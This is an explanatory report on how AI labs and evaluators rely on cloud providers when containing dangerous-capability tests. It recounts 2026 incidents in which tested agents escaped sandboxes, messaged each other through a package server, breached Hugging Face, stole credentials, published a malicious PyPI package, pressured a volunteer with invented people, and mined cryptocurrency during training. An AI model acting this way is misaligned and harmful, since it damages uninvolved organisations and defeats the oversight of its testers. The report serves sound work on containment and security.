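# Working with cloud providers on the safety of AI evaluations

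## Who controls what when an AI model runs on rented computers

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A cloud provider owns data centres where customers pay to run their own software. AI companies are among the heaviest users because the most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can pay up front for that many chips and the buildings to house them. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes providers natural intermediaries between AI companies and the governments that want to regulate them.

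Tests of whether a new model is dangerous often run on rented computers too. Testers ask the model to do things that would be harmful if done for real, using machines that belong to a cloud provider and share a network with its other customers. The kind of service the testers rent largely determines who can see what the model is doing and who can stop it.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Some of these evaluations resemble exams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a virology test with images, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. In other evaluations, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and then rate its help. Anthropic's rating scale runs from 0, for help that adds nothing beyond a textbook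 or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer.

Evaluations matter most to a cloud provider when they give the model a computer to use. A program runs the model's written commands on that computer and returns the results, and the model then writes its next commands based on those results. The model and this program together are called an "agent". Evaluators run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Containment means keeping the model from affecting anything outside the sandbox.

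These tests often use a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Labs, the companies that develop AI models, train them to refuse harmful requests and may add filters that block dangerous exchanges. But a refusal does not show whether the model could have done what was asked, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals or steal the model and train them out. One lab's safety framework, reproduced in part in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, using the best tools available. The lab still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

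Anthropic keeps what it calls a "helpful-only" version for this purpose. Several of its biology tests were prone to underperformance through refusals, so it took some of the scores from a helpful-only snapshot made earlier in training. (Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.)

Leaving the safeguards on can spoil a measurement badly. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the long computer tasks in one test. The service switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the middle of a task, so the evaluators compared the "untouched" tasks separately from those the older model had contributed to.

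When refusals are removed for a test, the model is more likely to attempt whatever task it is given, so containment has to prevent the harm that refusals might have prevented. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced refusals had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Labs, evaluators and providers

The evaluator may be a team inside the lab or a separate organisation. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also works with outside evaluators, who may test a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

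*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access and little time. It proposes three levels of access. "Black-box" access, the lowest, lets the evaluator send the model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access, the highest, also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals. "Grey-box" access lies between the two.

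Which computers hold the model also depends on how the evaluator gets access to it. With black-box access, the model normally stays on machines that the lab controls, and the evaluator's machines hold only the sandbox, with its tools and practice targets. A single test can therefore involve two customers renting from two different providers, and neither provider sees the whole test. If the evaluator instead receives a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, its machines hold the whole model, and anyone who manages to copy the weights has the whole model too.

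The largest general cloud providers are known as hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues list Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent among them, as well as companies such as Meta that build data centres mainly for their own use. Hyperscalers that sell to the public rent out nearly every kind of computing service, and some, such as Google, are also AI labs. GPU clouds such as Lambda and CoreWeave are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common chips for AI work.) Larger providers are more likely to offer ready-made tools for managing permissions, encrypting storage and controlling network traffic, so an evaluator who designs a sandbox around one provider's tools can't assume that a GPU cloud has the same ones.

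Platforms such as Modal take the customer a step further from the hardware. The customer hands over a container (a program bundled with the files it needs), and the platform finds a machine to run it on. The platform may itself rent machines from a larger provider, which puts one more company between the customer and the hardware.

### What the customer rents and what the provider sees

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a principle they call shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the provider responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. According to Google Cloud, the provider is always responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer is always responsible for its own data and for who may use it. Responsibility for everything else depends on the service.

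The most basic rental is a bare machine, a physical computer on which the customer is responsible for all the software. The provider still controls the network around it.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The provider runs software called a hypervisor, which can divide one physical machine into several virtual machines and keep them apart. AWS manages everything from the hypervisor and the physical machine's operating system down to the building. The customer manages the operating system inside the virtual machine, the software on it, the firewall settings, the login credentials and the permissions attached to the virtual machine.

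In a managed container cluster, the provider also runs the software that spreads containers across many machines. Google Cloud classes its version, Google Kubernetes Engine, among the services where it handles more of the controls than it does for virtual machines and shares responsibility for application settings and permissions. Platforms like Modal take on even more, since the customer has no machines to manage.

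With a hosted model, the customer sends text to a model that somebody else runs, without renting a machine. The operator, which may be the lab or a cloud provider, has access to more of the customer's data than under any other arrangement, because each prompt and answer passes through its systems. This access can be a problem for an evaluator with secret test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions.

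| What the customer rents | What the provider operates | What the customer must secure | What the provider ordinarily sees | What it ordinarily does not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machine | Building, power, hardware and surrounding network | All software, logins and data | Hours of use, power draw and volume of network traffic; chip activity only with difficulty | Programs, files, model weights, prompts and outputs |
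| Virtual machine | Also the host operating system and hypervisor | Operating system inside the machine, software, firewall settings, logins, attached permissions and data | Also, at some providers, how busy the chips and their memory are | Programs, files, model weights, prompts and outputs |
| Managed container cluster | Also the software that places containers on machines | Contents of the containers, application settings, permissions and data | Also which containers are running, how many and when they restart | What the programs inside the containers are doing |
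| Hosted model | The model and everything beneath it | Accounts, access keys and the choice of what to send | Prompts and answers, which the operator may keep | What the customer's own machines do with the answers |

A cloud provider with physical control of a machine could in principle read its memory, unless the hardware keeps data encrypted while in use (known as confidential computing). Providers don't do this in normal business. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and smaller firms, including Lambda and CoreWeave, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers widely collect telemetry, meaning records about the machines such as power use and traffic between them, for billing and maintenance. But the providers' systems are typically designed so that they can't inspect or keep a customer's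 code and data.

Some of this telemetry is very hard for a customer to falsify. The provider knows what hardware it supplied and for how long, because it bills for them. A customer can disguise power draw or chip activity, with some loss of efficiency. The gaps in the telemetry matter more to evaluators. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could probably tell a large training run from a large deployment but, without access to the customer's code and data, could not verify whether the customer had run a particular model evaluation. So a provider will not normally know that one of its machines holds a model being tested for dangerous abilities unless the customer tells it. It may notice egress, which is network traffic leaving an environment, but be unable to tell whether the test plan allowed it.

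Most of the mistakes that matter involve things the customer controls. Google Cloud attributes most cloud security breaches to misconfiguration. Providers have an interest in that explanation, but incidents in AI testing fit it. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, meant to isolate a series of cybersecurity tests from the internet, but a configuration error in the test environment left them connected. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* includes a case on Modal in which a customer had left an application open to the public without a login, and a model under test ran code in that customer's sandbox.

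Google Cloud also concedes that shared responsibility works poorly once something has gone wrong. It calls incident management an often overlooked area where the provider's and customer's duties "aren't easily defined", and says many investigations need the provider's close help. It offers customers "shared fate", which in practice means secure default configurations, closer guidance and access to cyber-insurance, but doesn't specify who should contact whom when a test goes wrong.

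### The control plane and the inside of a machine

Customers create and delete machines through the provider's control plane, the interface that also governs networks and permissions. Each request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can record which account made it and when. But the provider ordinarily has no record of the files, running programs and text a model produces, which stay inside the machine.

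This gives the provider a great deal of power over a machine but very little knowledge of what it is doing. The provider can switch the machine off or disconnect it without logging in. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a whole customer account as highly feasible and noted that providers commonly do it. They judged that in 2024 a provider could not act against a particular model because of its behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that sees something alarming may therefore have to either stop everything the customer is running or leave it all alone.

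The separation also has a weakness that is important for AI tests. A customer attaches permissions to a virtual machine so that software on the machine can make requests to the control plane. A model that can run commands on the machine may be able to use the same permissions. If they include creating new machines, the model can do so, however carefully the evaluator has locked down the files and programs inside the first one. The provider will have a record of the request, but it will look like any other request from that customer.

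### The first tests with a cloud account

Some of the earliest evaluations of this kind deliberately gave a model a cloud account. In 2023 ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR, was studying autonomous replication, which it defined as the ability of an AI to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, broke the idea into parts. A model would have to earn money, spend it on computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new systems and improve them, and recognise when a plan was failing and change it. They did not require the model to be able to steal its own weights from the lab, because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if somebody leaked or stole them.

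The group built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The agents reached these models through the labs' own services, but ran their commands on a separate virtual machine. Two of the tasks came with an AWS account. One was to rent a server and get GPT-J, a freely available language model, working on it. The other was to download a second model, LLaMA-7B, and retrain it to handle longer texts.

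An overseer watched each run and could intervene. Before the agent took any action that would affect the outside world, the overseer checked that it was safe, and sometimes blocked it and made up a plausible result. One task asked for a phishing email to a student who had agreed to take part. The overseer would redirect any such email and play the part of the student. Overseers also edited out refusals so that the agent would continue. In one phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6 percent of the agent's actions.

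The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody also ran evaluations partway through training. That caution is more useful now than the scores, which describe models from early 2023 and not current ones. The set-up's safety depended heavily on a person checking risky actions before they took effect, and Anthropic now counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

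## Evaluations that reached the open internet, and who noticed

A person watched each of the 48 runs in the 2023 tests, but by 2026 there were far too many runs for that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which the company started only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

Between April and July 2026, models under test at several labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, got onto the open internet and acted against real people and organisations. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of whether cloud providers can help with containment. In each incident, traffic left a machine over a network that somebody ran, so it could be observed, but who noticed it and how late varied considerably.

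### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI ran its own test using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and build a working attack on it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of those tasks before the incident, and some may have no solution. Agents that were stuck tended to look for the answer elsewhere, and 93 percent of the tasks they went on to discuss with each other were among those 198.

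The agents worked without the filters that OpenAI puts on its public models, in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet to fetch them. The server, which OpenAI hosted using another company's software, was the weak point throughout.

Agents were misusing the server well before they harmed anyone outside. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then began using the server as a message board. On 26 May, agents used it to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

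A month later, on 27 June, the security staff got their own warning when a monitoring tool alerted them to a port sweep inside the research environment, meaning that something was trying one network entry point after another to see which would respond. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

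The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator privileges. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through the rebuilt server.

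OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. That understates the problem, because its staff saw part of what was happening in late May, late June and early July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate the message board or what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Detection worked reasonably well, but nobody put the sightings together and kept the tests off until the company understood them.

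### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's agents inferred that it might hold answers to their tasks. The agents first extracted secrets from its production systems early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon (UTC). In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

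Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company uses a language model to separate likely attacks from the daily noise in its security telemetry, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. Hugging Face reconstructed what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

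At this stage OpenAI thought it might be a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had accessed its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own research network.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had got back onto the internet, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to a response. It flagged unusual identity-related calls, which are requests to the systems that decide which accounts and programs may do what. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud-hosted store of passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

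Responders first linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its evidence included the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

Cloud providers were in a position to see some of this. Also on 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud account. Load balancers distribute incoming traffic among the machines behind them, and these may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. The control plane would ordinarily have recorded the requests to create them, but those requests carried OpenAI's own credentials.

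The calls that set off the alert may have been recorded in the same layer. OpenAI does not say which records its tool was reading, but it connects the calls to "roles", the usual word for bundles of permissions in a cloud account. If this interpretation is right, OpenAI's tool was reading evidence produced by the provider's systems. OpenAI mentions no warning from the provider.

The agents also exploited the customer application on Modal that had no login. They were running code there on 9 July, relayed traffic through it, and on 12 July connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation had not been breached. Modal had no obvious reason to step in, since from its side a customer's container was sending traffic to other online services. OpenAI reports no alarm from Modal or the customer.

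Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what researchers working for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, learned in six days at OpenAI. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those figures come from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

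The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so they did not test its account of what it detected and when. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the dates of the break-in, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI is the only source for the warnings of May and June, though a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

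### Irregular's open connection

The failures in the tests that Irregular hosted for other labs were less noticeable. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

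Anthropic found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs affected the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, but this did not lead anyone back to the test. Anthropic discovered the run on its own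 and then told the PyPI team what had happened.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it found that the application was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Contacting thousands of unrelated machines stands out in network records, even to someone who cannot read the traffic itself, so it would have been a good trigger for an alarm at Irregular or its network provider.

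Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

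Anthropic's reviewers took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months, so the evidence can't have been very obscure, although they knew what to look for after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have revealed the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It was also discussing an outside review with METR.

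Google's case surfaced later but happened at about the same time. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story first. Here too the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular told the *Journal* that the internet connection was unintentional. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

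Irregular notified the labs in late July, about two months after the event, and Google's case became public about seven weeks later. Sabin mentions no alarm at the time from Google, Irregular or the three companies. Anthropic's first incident came earlier, in April, although TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* suggested that Google's might be the earliest of the breakouts.

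OpenAI and Meta also had trouble with Irregular's tests. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation. Irregular describes the Google incident as an issue already reported for other labs. The four labs that had incidents shared an evaluator and, by its account, a fault, so the incidents aren't fully independent evidence. Neither Anthropic nor Sabin names the company whose machines or network Irregular used, so readers can't tell from these accounts whether a provider could have given a warning.

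### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them over its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

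AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines, away from its other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI blames some of the behaviour on faulty instructions, which in a number of runs made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

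On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, a service that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, far faster than any of OpenAI's responses. However, the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier.

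Only the agent's use of an anonymity network triggered the alert. Its traffic to GitHub, where programmers share code, had not, presumably because such traffic is normal. AISI says its general monitoring picked up the anomaly afterwards, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A cloud provider would probably have done no better. It might have noticed the anonymity network, but it would not have known that the customer was testing AI agents, or that AISI had allowed them online only to fetch tools.

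The programmer and writer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run such agents without any network sandboxing. He was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, given that choice and the disabled filters. AISI does not respond to such criticism in its report, but it accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It also says that the extent and severity were beyond what it had anticipated. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

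### Alibaba Cloud's firewall

In one case, a cloud provider's firewall raised the alarm, though during training rather than an evaluation. Alibaba's researchers were training ROME, a model designed to act as an agent, partly on Alibaba Cloud. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a traffic filter the provider operates for its customers, flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic.

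The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured egress rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs with no clear timing pattern, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and training records. They found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.

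In the most striking episode, the model opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The team also found it diverting rented chips to mine cryptocurrency. No task had called for any of this, and the training results showed no sign of it.

The firewall showed that traffic was breaking a rule and when, but it could not show that a model was the cause. The training records could, but the researchers checked them only because the firewall had given them times to look up. This is the best example so far of the two layers working together. It is of limited use as a guide for others because Alibaba owns both the cloud and the lab, so an alert crosses fewer organizational boundaries than one from a hyperscaler to an independent evaluator. The alert also came from an automated product, and there is no indication that the provider's own staff had noticed anything.

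### Could a provider have done more?

| Test | Who ran the environment | What failed | Who noticed, and by what signal | How long it took | Provider's signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | OpenAI | A shared package server opened a way to the internet | Hugging Face, from its security telemetry; then OpenAI, from identity-related calls | 11 days from renewed internet access to OpenAI's alert | Control-plane records probably existed; no reported warning from the provider |
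| Same attack, container on Modal | A Modal customer | An application had no login | No alarm reported at the time; OpenAI later investigated | Unknown | No reported warning; platform not breached |
| Anthropic | Irregular | A misunderstanding left the internet connection open | Anthropic, from transcripts | About three months for the earliest case | Unknown; neither company had reviewed network logs thoroughly |
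| Google | Irregular | An unintended internet connection | Irregular told Google; original signal unknown | About two months | Unknown |
| AISI | AISI | Agents misused internet access that AISI had allowed | AISI's security team, from unusual outbound traffic | Three days, then an hour to contain | AISI's own monitoring raised the alarm |
| ROME (training) | Alibaba's researchers, on Alibaba Cloud | The model acted outside its sandbox's limits | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, from policy violations | Alarm during training; several runs to find the cause | Raised the alarm |

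Among these cases, a signal from the provider's layer caught one. In the others, such signals were missing, nobody read them in time, or the published accounts don't establish whether they existed. If Irregular's incidents are counted as a single fault, there are four separate failures, which is too few to estimate a rate. The sample is also skewed, because incidents that a provider stopped quietly or that nobody noticed might never become public. Anthropic's three incidents would probably have gone unnoticed for longer if OpenAI had not published first.

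A sceptic could say, with good reason, that the table lists customers' mistakes, none of which a provider was in a position to fix. Rented machines often have internet access because most customers want it, and a provider that cut it off on suspicion alone would disrupt legitimate business. OpenAI's weak point was software it had chosen to host, and AISI had opened the connection itself. Under the principle of shared responsibility, the customer is responsible for all of this.

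The customer also has better access to the evidence. OpenAI says that the monitor it now runs over its models' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but no cloud provider could make a similar claim without access to the customer's data.

The objection is weakest for Irregular's tests, because those machines were supposed to send nothing to the internet. A provider that knew this could have caught the problem by counting outbound traffic, without understanding the test or reading any files. Irregular or Anthropic could have run the same check more easily, but each company believed something false about the connection and had no reason to look. If either had needed to tell a third company which machines should be offline, they might have discovered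 the misunderstanding before the first run.

The AISI case supports the opposite conclusion. When a test allows general internet access, the provider cannot distinguish a permitted download from an attack on an uninvolved party unless the agent does something crude. The provider could enforce a short list of permitted destinations, but AISI would first have had to limit the test to such a list.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. By 19 July its agents had administrator access to a research cluster and credentials for the security monitoring tool. In that situation, a record kept by a company whose systems the agents had not entered would be valuable. A rule against internet-facing load balancers could also have blocked at least one of their changes, but the provider would have needed to know in advance that this part of the account should never be exposed to the internet. OpenAI has since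 added similar controls.

An extra alert probably would not have helped in June. The responders already knew which evaluation had caused the port sweep and how the agents were using the package server. A cloud provider could not have told them that much, and the decision to let the run continue would still have been OpenAI's.

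## What to ask a provider's technical staff, and what they can change

A provider could have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests only if it had known that those machines should have been offline. Customers used to routinely tell providers about security tests. AWS (2016) told customers to request authorisation before a penetration test (a simulated attack meant to find weaknesses in a system) because such tests "can be indistinguishable from abusive behavior". AWS had explained in an earlier post that it set up this procedure to avoid responding to a customer's test as if it were a real attack.

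AWS no longer requires approval for ordinary penetration tests, and Microsoft dropped the requirement for Azure on 15 June 2017. This was sensible for companies checking their own websites, but the approval requests also told a provider's staff that a test was coming. Evaluators of AI models now have to tell the staff themselves.

### What the staff know that the customer doesn't

Heim and colleagues found that a provider normally can't tell which evaluation a customer is running. Its automatic abuse systems therefore have to classify a test by its traffic. They may misclassify a permitted test as an attack and interrupt it. Microsoft monitors traffic into and out of Azure for abuse, and concedes that it occasionally flags legitimate tests. Abuse systems may also miss a real escape because it looks like normal use, as AISI's own monitoring did when agents misused GitHub. An engineer who works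 on the abuse system can say roughly what would trigger it and what it would then do.

Engineers also know which default settings leave a connection to the internet open. Lambda's *Firewalls* describes rules for incoming traffic only, but a customer who hears that its machines are "behind a firewall" could easily assume that outgoing traffic is blocked too. Lambda's *Security posture* describes another default on its 1-Click Clusters, which are ready-made groups of GPU machines. Each machine runs JupyterLab, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, and anyone with the right access token can reach it from the internet through a public tunnel. Customers can change this default if they know about it.

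Defaults can also give a model unintended permissions. GitLab's *Google Cloud Security Best Practices* warns that Google attaches to new virtual machines a default account that gives every program on them editing rights over the whole project. Providers change such defaults, so it's worth asking which ones currently apply to the customer's account.

Lambda's *Access and security* says that the company keeps audit events for six months, which would have been long enough to cover Anthropic's earliest incident. But the listed events are actions such as launching a machine, creating an access key or changing a firewall rule, and they don't include network traffic. A customer investigating an old run could find out whether somebody had changed the firewall, but not which outside computers the model had contacted.

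Customers can find out some of this themselves by reading the documentation, listing the permissions on a machine and trying to reach the internet from inside it. They should do all of that, and a direct test is better evidence than an engineer's assurance. But they should also ask the provider's staff, because they can only test the routes they have thought of, can't see how the abuse system works, and may not discover that a record was never kept until they need it. Irregular and Anthropic had such tools and didn't think to use them in time.

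### What the published rules allow

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all let customers attack their own machines without asking first. AWS's permission covers tests launched from a customer's account as well as tests against it. Google asks customers in its *Cloud Security FAQ* to follow its terms and make sure their tests affect only their own projects. The providers' rules differ more for elaborate exercises, such as many cybersecurity evaluations of AI models.

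AWS asks customers to request permission for what it calls "simulated events". These include capture-the-flag exercises, malware tests, simulated phishing and red-team exercises, in which one group plays the attacker. The customer fills in a form describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. Tests like Irregular's appear to need this form. AWS probably had human players in mind, and it doesn't say in its guidance whether a model working alone in a closed sandbox counts. An evaluator should either submit the form or get written confirmation from AWS that it isn't required.

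*What Is AWS Penetration Testing*, a guide by Cobalt, which sells such tests, says that AWS requires approval for tests involving remote command and control, meaning a channel that an attacker uses to control a machine from elsewhere. Many AI evaluations look similar from the outside, because the model sends commands to a sandbox on another company's machines.

Microsoft doesn't ask to approve tests, but an outside tester needs written authorisation from whoever owns the resources. Microsoft's rules still apply when a customer uses Azure only as the base for testing systems hosted elsewhere. Its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* even encourages customers to try breaking out of certain shared containers, as long as they stop and report it immediately if they succeed. A human tester can follow that rule, but an AI agent might carry on. The evaluator can't promise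 that the agent will stop, and may be running the test to find out whether it does.

Google forbids customers to use its services to distribute viruses, worms and similar items, but it's unclear from the policy whether this covers copying one between two of the customer's own practice machines. The rules are clearer for denial-of-service tests, which flood a system with traffic to see whether it copes. Microsoft bans customers from running these tests and points to approved simulation partners. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* also requires that a partner run any simulation that uses many sources at once. These rules can matter even to an evaluator who plans no such test, because OpenAI's agents overloaded a server without anyone having planned it.

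| Provider | Allowed without notice | Needs permission | Forbidden | Enforcement | Where to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Penetration tests against or from the customer's own resources | Simulated events; network stress tests above AWS's limits, with 14 business days' notice | Testing AWS's own services; violating the security of any system | AWS may investigate and disable resources | Abuse form or trust-and-safety email address |
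| Google Cloud | Penetration tests of the customer's own projects | Testing Google's services for weaknesses, which the customer's agreement must expressly permit | Distributing malicious code; disrupting other customers | Suspension or termination; customers can appeal against automated warnings | Vulnerability reward programme for flaws; console for appeals |
| Microsoft Azure | Penetration tests and port scans of the customer's own resources | Outside testers need the resource owner's written authorisation | Denial-of-service tests; using other people's credentials; phishing others from Azure | Interruption of tests, even valid ones; suspension, termination or legal action for violations | Microsoft Security Response Center for flaws |
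| Lambda | No general rule on its security pages | Ask in writing | Ask in writing | Can suspend or ban users, since its audit log has entries for both | Security email address, for abuse and flaws |

The row for Lambda is short because its security pages are mostly about how it protects its own systems, with little on what customers may attack. Lambda invites anyone who believes they are a victim of abuse from its infrastructure to write to its security team, and offers to help investigate where it can. An evaluator planning a cyber test there has more to discuss with the provider's staff than it would at a hyperscaler.

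Tests of a hosted model's safeguards come under different rules. AWS bans intentionally circumventing safety filters in its AI services, including for other companies' models offered through them, and can ask customers to explain their intended uses. Some evaluations are designed to get around these filters, so evaluators running them should get a written exception or run the model elsewhere. Microsoft encourages attempts to break through the boundaries of AI systems but forbids extracting model weights.

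None of these permissions covers an escape. AWS forbids customers from violating the security of any network or computer, whoever owns it. Its customer agreement also treats customers as having done anything they permit or help others to do, so a lab that lends its account to an outside evaluator is responsible for the evaluator's conduct. A violation doesn't automatically mean losing the account. When AWS decides whether a customer has broken its acceptable-use policy, it may consider the customer's processes for preventing and finding prohibited activity. A written containment plan could therefore help a lab keep its account as well as contain the model.

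Waiting times can be a problem too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. Google says it answers appeals against automated warnings within two business days, which could be a large part of that time. AWS's 14 business days for a large network stress test would be longer than all of it. Testers therefore have to start talking to the provider before the model arrives. That's usually possible, since most arrangements don't depend on the model.

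### Whom to approach, and in what order

An outside evaluator should get the lab's consent before contacting anyone. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give evaluators access voluntarily and that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A lab may not want a provider to learn that it has a new model, especially if the provider is also a competitor.

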